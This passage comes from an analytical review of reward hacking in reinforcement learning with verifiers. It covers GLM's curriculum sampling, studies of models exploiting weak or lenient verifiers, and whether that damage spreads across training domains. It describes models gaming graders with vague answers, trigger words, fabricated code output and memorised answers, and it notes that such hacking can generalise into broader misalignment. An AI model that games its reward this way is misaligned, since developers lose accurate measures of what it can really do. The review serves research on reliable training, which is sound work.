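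The team says RLCS is mainly for faster training and better performance, and the oversampling rule is for keeping batches steady. It does not present either as a cure for reward hacking. It writes that RLCS "significantly accelerates model improvement", but reports no ablation, meaning a matched run without RLCS. The reported gains of up to 10.6% for GLM-4.5V compare the model before and after all of its RL training, so they do not show how much RLCS contributed.

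### Curriculum sampling with a fooled verifier

RLCS relies on verifiers to measure difficulty, so a fooled verifier should also distort the choice of questions. The team does not discuss this, and what follows is inference from how the method works. Take a hard question for which the model gradually learns a vague answer that the judge accepts:

| Stage | Right | Vague but accepted | Rejected | Real accuracy | Measured accuracy | Likely response of RLCS |
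|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hack | 1 | 0 | 7 | 12.5% | 12.5% | Sample less |
| Hack spreading | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12.5% | 50% | Sample more |
| Hack complete | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0% | 100% | Sample less |

In the middle stage, the question looks ideal for training, so RLCS would sample it more often when extra practice reinforces the hack. The rule that keeps evenly split groups would also favour it. Once the hack is complete, the question looks trivial and RLCS would rarely sample it, which limits further damage but gives the model little practice on a question it cannot answer.

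An erratic verifier could do more lasting harm, because its groups would stay mixed and its questions would never look easy. If the team picks the most evenly mixed groups from the whole batch rather than within each domain, a domain with such a verifier would also get more than its planned share of the updates.

A verifier that rejects correct answers also distorts the measurement. Suppose the model always answers a question correctly but the verifier rejects 14% of correct answers at random. All eight rollouts pass 0.86⁸ = 30% of the time, so 70% of groups look mixed although the model has nothing left to learn. In practice the errors are less independent, which would make mixed groups less common. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based verifier's errors on rollouts from the same group.

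The human difficulty ratings could help expose a hack because they do not depend on the verifier. If experts rate a question as very hard and the model suddenly passes it every time, either the model has improved a great deal or it is exploiting a flaw in the grading. Reading a few of its answers would usually show which.

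## Does the finding hold in other training runs?

The GLM team warns that models learn to exploit weak verifiers, that exploitation in one domain lowers performance in others, and that a mixed run therefore needs a strong verifier in every domain. Other researchers have produced plenty of evidence that models exploit weak verifiers. There is much less evidence on whether the damage spreads between domains, and there are some reasons to doubt that every verifier has to be strong.

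### Do models exploit weak verifiers?

The cleanest test comes from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, which trained two identical models in the same way except for the verifier. The task was to find a rule that explains why some toy trains go east and others west, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". One verifier checked only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The other renamed the trains before checking, so a list of names would fail but a real rule would still work. The gap between the reward the model earned and the reward it would have earned after renaming kept widening with the simpler verifier but stayed near zero with the renaming one. The simpler verifier therefore caused the hacking, at least on this kind of logic puzzle.

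For vision-language models, the most thorough study is by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, mainly on safety questions, where the model sees an image and a request and has to decide whether to answer or refuse. A much larger model then judged how many responses were hacks. The researchers compared three rewards. The "outcome-only" reward scored the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A better reward also looked for keywords from a reference answer. The most elaborate one added a keyword check for whether the response mentioned what was in the image. The hacking rates on clear-cut questions were:

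| Model size | Outcome-only | With reference answer | With reference answer and visual keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The rates were higher on ambiguous questions, reaching 48.1% for the 2B model with the outcome-only reward. But that reward was very crude. The GLM team's weak verifiers presumably checked answers against a reference, so the middle column is a closer comparison.

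The visual keywords increased hacking at every size, because a model can name objects without looking at them properly. On chart questions, the researchers instead used a large vision-language model to judge the visual evidence, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that rewarding visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. This is plausible, but they tested the keywords and the judge on different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. They also used the same judge to measure hacking on the safety questions. A model trained against it could learn to write answers that it wrongly accepts, which would make hacking look rarer than it is.

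Yao and colleagues also compared training algorithms in a stress test that rewarded one exact refusal phrase with +5 and anything else with −1. Hacking rates were 48–53% under GRPO and 67–68% under RLOO, a related method that compares each rollout with the average of the others. Under DAPO, the rate was 67.2% for the 2B model and 45.5% for the 8B model. GRPO therefore probably did not make the GLM team's run unusually vulnerable to hacking.

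Some weak verifiers go unexploited, though. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete software tests accepted wrong programs and so inflated the training reward. The problem did not grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems was unaffected. Chance also affects whether a run collapses. In another study they cite, ten training runs used the same LLM judge and differed only in their random seeds. Five of them collapsed on mathematics questions, mostly because the model had learned to give empty answers.

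### Random errors and exploitable errors

Studies that find RLVR tolerant of bad grading mostly use random errors, and some arithmetic shows why these do less harm. Let $FP$ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and $FN$ the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns $1 - FN$ on average and a wrong one earns $FP$, so the average benefit of being right is

$$J = 1 - FP - FN$$

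If the verifier rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, right answers get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so $J$ is 0.6. Errors will sometimes push the model towards wrong answers in a single group of rollouts, but over many groups the rewards favour right answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors mainly slow learning as long as $J$ is above zero, and its experiments on programming tasks support this. When $J$ is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and when it is negative, they favour wrong answers.

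When a model can exploit a judge's errors, $J$ changes during training. Suppose the judge's only flaw is that it accepts every vague answer, and that 2% of the model's wrong answers are vague at the start. $FP$ is then 0.02 and $J$ is 0.98, so the judge looks almost perfect. If the model learns to be vague whenever it would otherwise be wrong, $FP$ rises to 1 and $J$ falls to 0, although the judge has not changed.

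The harm a flawed verifier does depends on what the flaw rewards. Egashira and colleagues altered an arithmetic verifier so that it accepted any response containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that the model reached 85.6% accuracy with a sound verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". In the "Certainly" run, the model opened with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. In the "python" run, it wrote some code and made up the output.

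Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. If it is positive, the rewarded behaviour is compatible with good answers, and training tends to level off early. If it is negative and the behaviour is already common, accuracy tends to collapse. Rare behaviours with a negative conditional advantage usually die out, because correct answers earn the same reward without them.

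A vague answer such as "a correct number between 0 and 10" cannot be correct, so it is more like "python" than "Certainly". It should disappear if it is rare and the model often answers correctly, so this hack may take hold on hard questions.

The GLM team cites *Spurious Rewards* (2025), the best-known evidence that bad rewards can be harmless. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and Gupta and Joshi report that its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse.

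Later work has made the result look less general. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen before. Accuracy rose steadily only with correct rewards. Training was unstable with random rewards, and accuracy collapsed with inverted rewards. Gupta and Joshi also cite a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The Qwen model reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model did so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise attributes gains in Qwen models to training that leads them to recall memorised answers.

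*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation, linking the effect of random rewards to the clipping rule, which changes how varied the model's output is. It argues that its own training data was not contaminated, but acknowledges reports that Qwen's developers had trained on test sets such as MATH-500. Memorising test questions is enough to inflate a score. Gupta and Joshi regard the cause as unsettled. Whichever explanation is right, a random reward has no pattern for a model to exploit, so these gains do not show that a hackable verifier is safe.

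Tolerance of other grading errors varies too:

- *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports graceful results with moderate random errors in programming, but notes that its controlled experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots".
- *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the references wrong, but their performance on graph problems suffered at 50%, as did Llama's performance.
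- *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found signs of collapse on AIME problems after 400 steps with wrong references. Five newer algorithms, including DAPO, did no better than GRPO.

### Does the damage reach other domains?

No published study appears to have replicated the central GLM result. A replication would need to train a model on several domains, one with a hackable verifier and the rest with sound ones, and measure accuracy in the rest.

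The closest analogue is *Maco-RL* (2026), in which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on a mixture of code repair, terminal commands and office tasks. The LLM judge for the office tasks was too lenient towards invalid tool calls, which contributed to repeated collapses in the reward for those tasks. They then strengthened the checks, shortened the rollouts and gave malformed calls zero reward, after which training stayed stable from step 170 to step 270. A lenient judge can therefore help to destabilise a mixed run. However, the reported collapses were in the office tasks themselves, and the researchers made several repairs at once.

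Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that updates from other domains can make one domain collapse even when the verifiers stay the same. In one run, each update used only one of four task types (the team had added feature development to the mixture), and the types took turns. The office reward fell to zero by step 25, and the model began to fail at using tools. In the other run, every update combined all four types, and training was stable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the three updates between one office update and the next changed how the model used its tools.

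This makes the GLM team's idea that training in one domain can damage others more believable, but it also shows that a bad verifier isn't the only possible cause. The GLM team combined its domains in every update, so the cause seen here probably doesn't explain its training collapse.

There is also some evidence that bad grading lowers scores outside the graded task. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Cai and colleagues in which a Llama model trained with a faulty rule-based verifier fell from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Most studies of noisy rewards find a smaller loss than this in the graded task itself. But unlike the GLM model, the Llama model was not also receiving sound rewards for science questions.

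Work on mixing domains is more reassuring. In *To Mix or To Merge*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and agent tasks. They compared one mixed run with five separate runs whose models they then merged. The two approaches performed about equally well, averaging 61.2 and 61.0 over nine benchmarks. The mixed run took 10,051 GPU hours, 63.7% of the 15,779 used by the separate runs, partly because it ran for 1,000 steps and they ran for 2,000 in total.

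Wang and colleagues saw little interference between domains, but they used deterministic verifiers throughout and write that such rewards eliminate reward hacking. They therefore did not test what happens when one domain has a bad verifier. Their results also show that training in one domain can strongly affect another. Training on mathematics alone raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 42.7 to 58.5, more than training on science did. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), a study of mathematics, programming and puzzles, found both mutual gains and conflicts.

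NVIDIA's experience seems to contradict the GLM team's more directly. The company trained earlier models on different tasks in separate stages, but trained the Nemotron 3 family on all of them at once, which NVIDIA (2025) found "more stable, less prone to reward hacking and overall better". *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds that training on 21 environments (sets of tasks, each with its own tools and grading) together gave stable gains, while training on one alone caused severe regressions on other benchmarks. NVIDIA gives no hacking rates, and its new models differ from the old ones in other ways, so it is hard to say how much mixing tasks helped.

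Still, mixing could make hacking rarer but a successful hack more damaging. If Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments are a guide, a trick that works in only one of 21 environments may never spread, while one that fools judges in many of them could.

Training settings also matter. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each question, all ten of Li and colleagues' runs suppressed those answers at the three lowest learning rates and amplified them at the two highest. Two teams with equally weak verifiers could therefore get opposite results.

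Hacking can also spread while a model's accuracy improves. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks, and the models then also cheated on a different programming test without tools. When the researchers mixed in training on a written constitution, one model's success rate on the original, solvable versions of the test problems rose from 66% to 82%.

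According to Li and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that reward hacking learned in production training can generalise into broader misalignment. This change in behaviour might not show up in a model's scores on science or mathematics questions. The GLM team reported a fall in such scores, so neither result confirms the other.

### Does every domain need a strong verifier?

A verifier can be too inaccurate to improve a model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with LLM judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But accuracy only roughly predicts how much a model will improve. In another study they cite, a verifier far more accurate than a rule-based one improved the trained model by just 0.8 points.

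Which verifier errors a team fixes may matter more than how many it fixes. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from a verifier, and the resulting models differed by up to 38 percentage points in accuracy. They recommend looking first for wrong answers that the model already gives to many questions. For a team with limited time, this advice is more useful than being told to strengthen every verifier.

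A domain may not need its own verifier. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) mixed mathematics and chat questions and graded both with one reward model. The trained model kept the gains in mathematics and made most of the possible gains in chat, although a verifier still helped with the hardest mathematics problems. The reward model may have been good at judging mathematics, so this result doesn't show that a weak grader would be enough.

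Many developers continue to train on large mixtures. The GLM team did so with GLM-5V-Turbo, after warning about weak verifiers. NVIDIA trained on all available environments in a single stage in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It trained jointly again in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), sending each response to the verifier or reward model for its environment.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 120 billion parameters on 147 environments. It lists reward hacks such as leaked reference solutions, lookup tables and constant answers, and explains how the team hardened the environments. The model's average score on 16 benchmarks held out of training rose from 46.3% to 51.8% in 200 steps. Some flaws are probably unavoidable with that many environments, and it would be surprising if each one could make the whole run fail. But the amount of effort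 the team put into finding them suggests that it did not consider them harmless.

Some developers use RL to train specialists in different domains, then combine them through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. Zhang and colleagues list GLM-5, which Zhipu AI released in February 2026, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 as examples. Separate training prevents a bad reward in one domain from affecting the others during RL, and it lets developers inspect each specialist before combining them. However, it may reduce performance. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a jointly trained model averaged 68.4% on three benchmarks, compared with 64.3% for three specialists on their respective tasks, using a similar amount of compute.

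Distillation can also pass on hacks. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, six models learned from worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the models began to hack within 100 steps of later RL, and their real performance collapsed. A developer who trains specialists separately still has to check each one for hacking before combining them.
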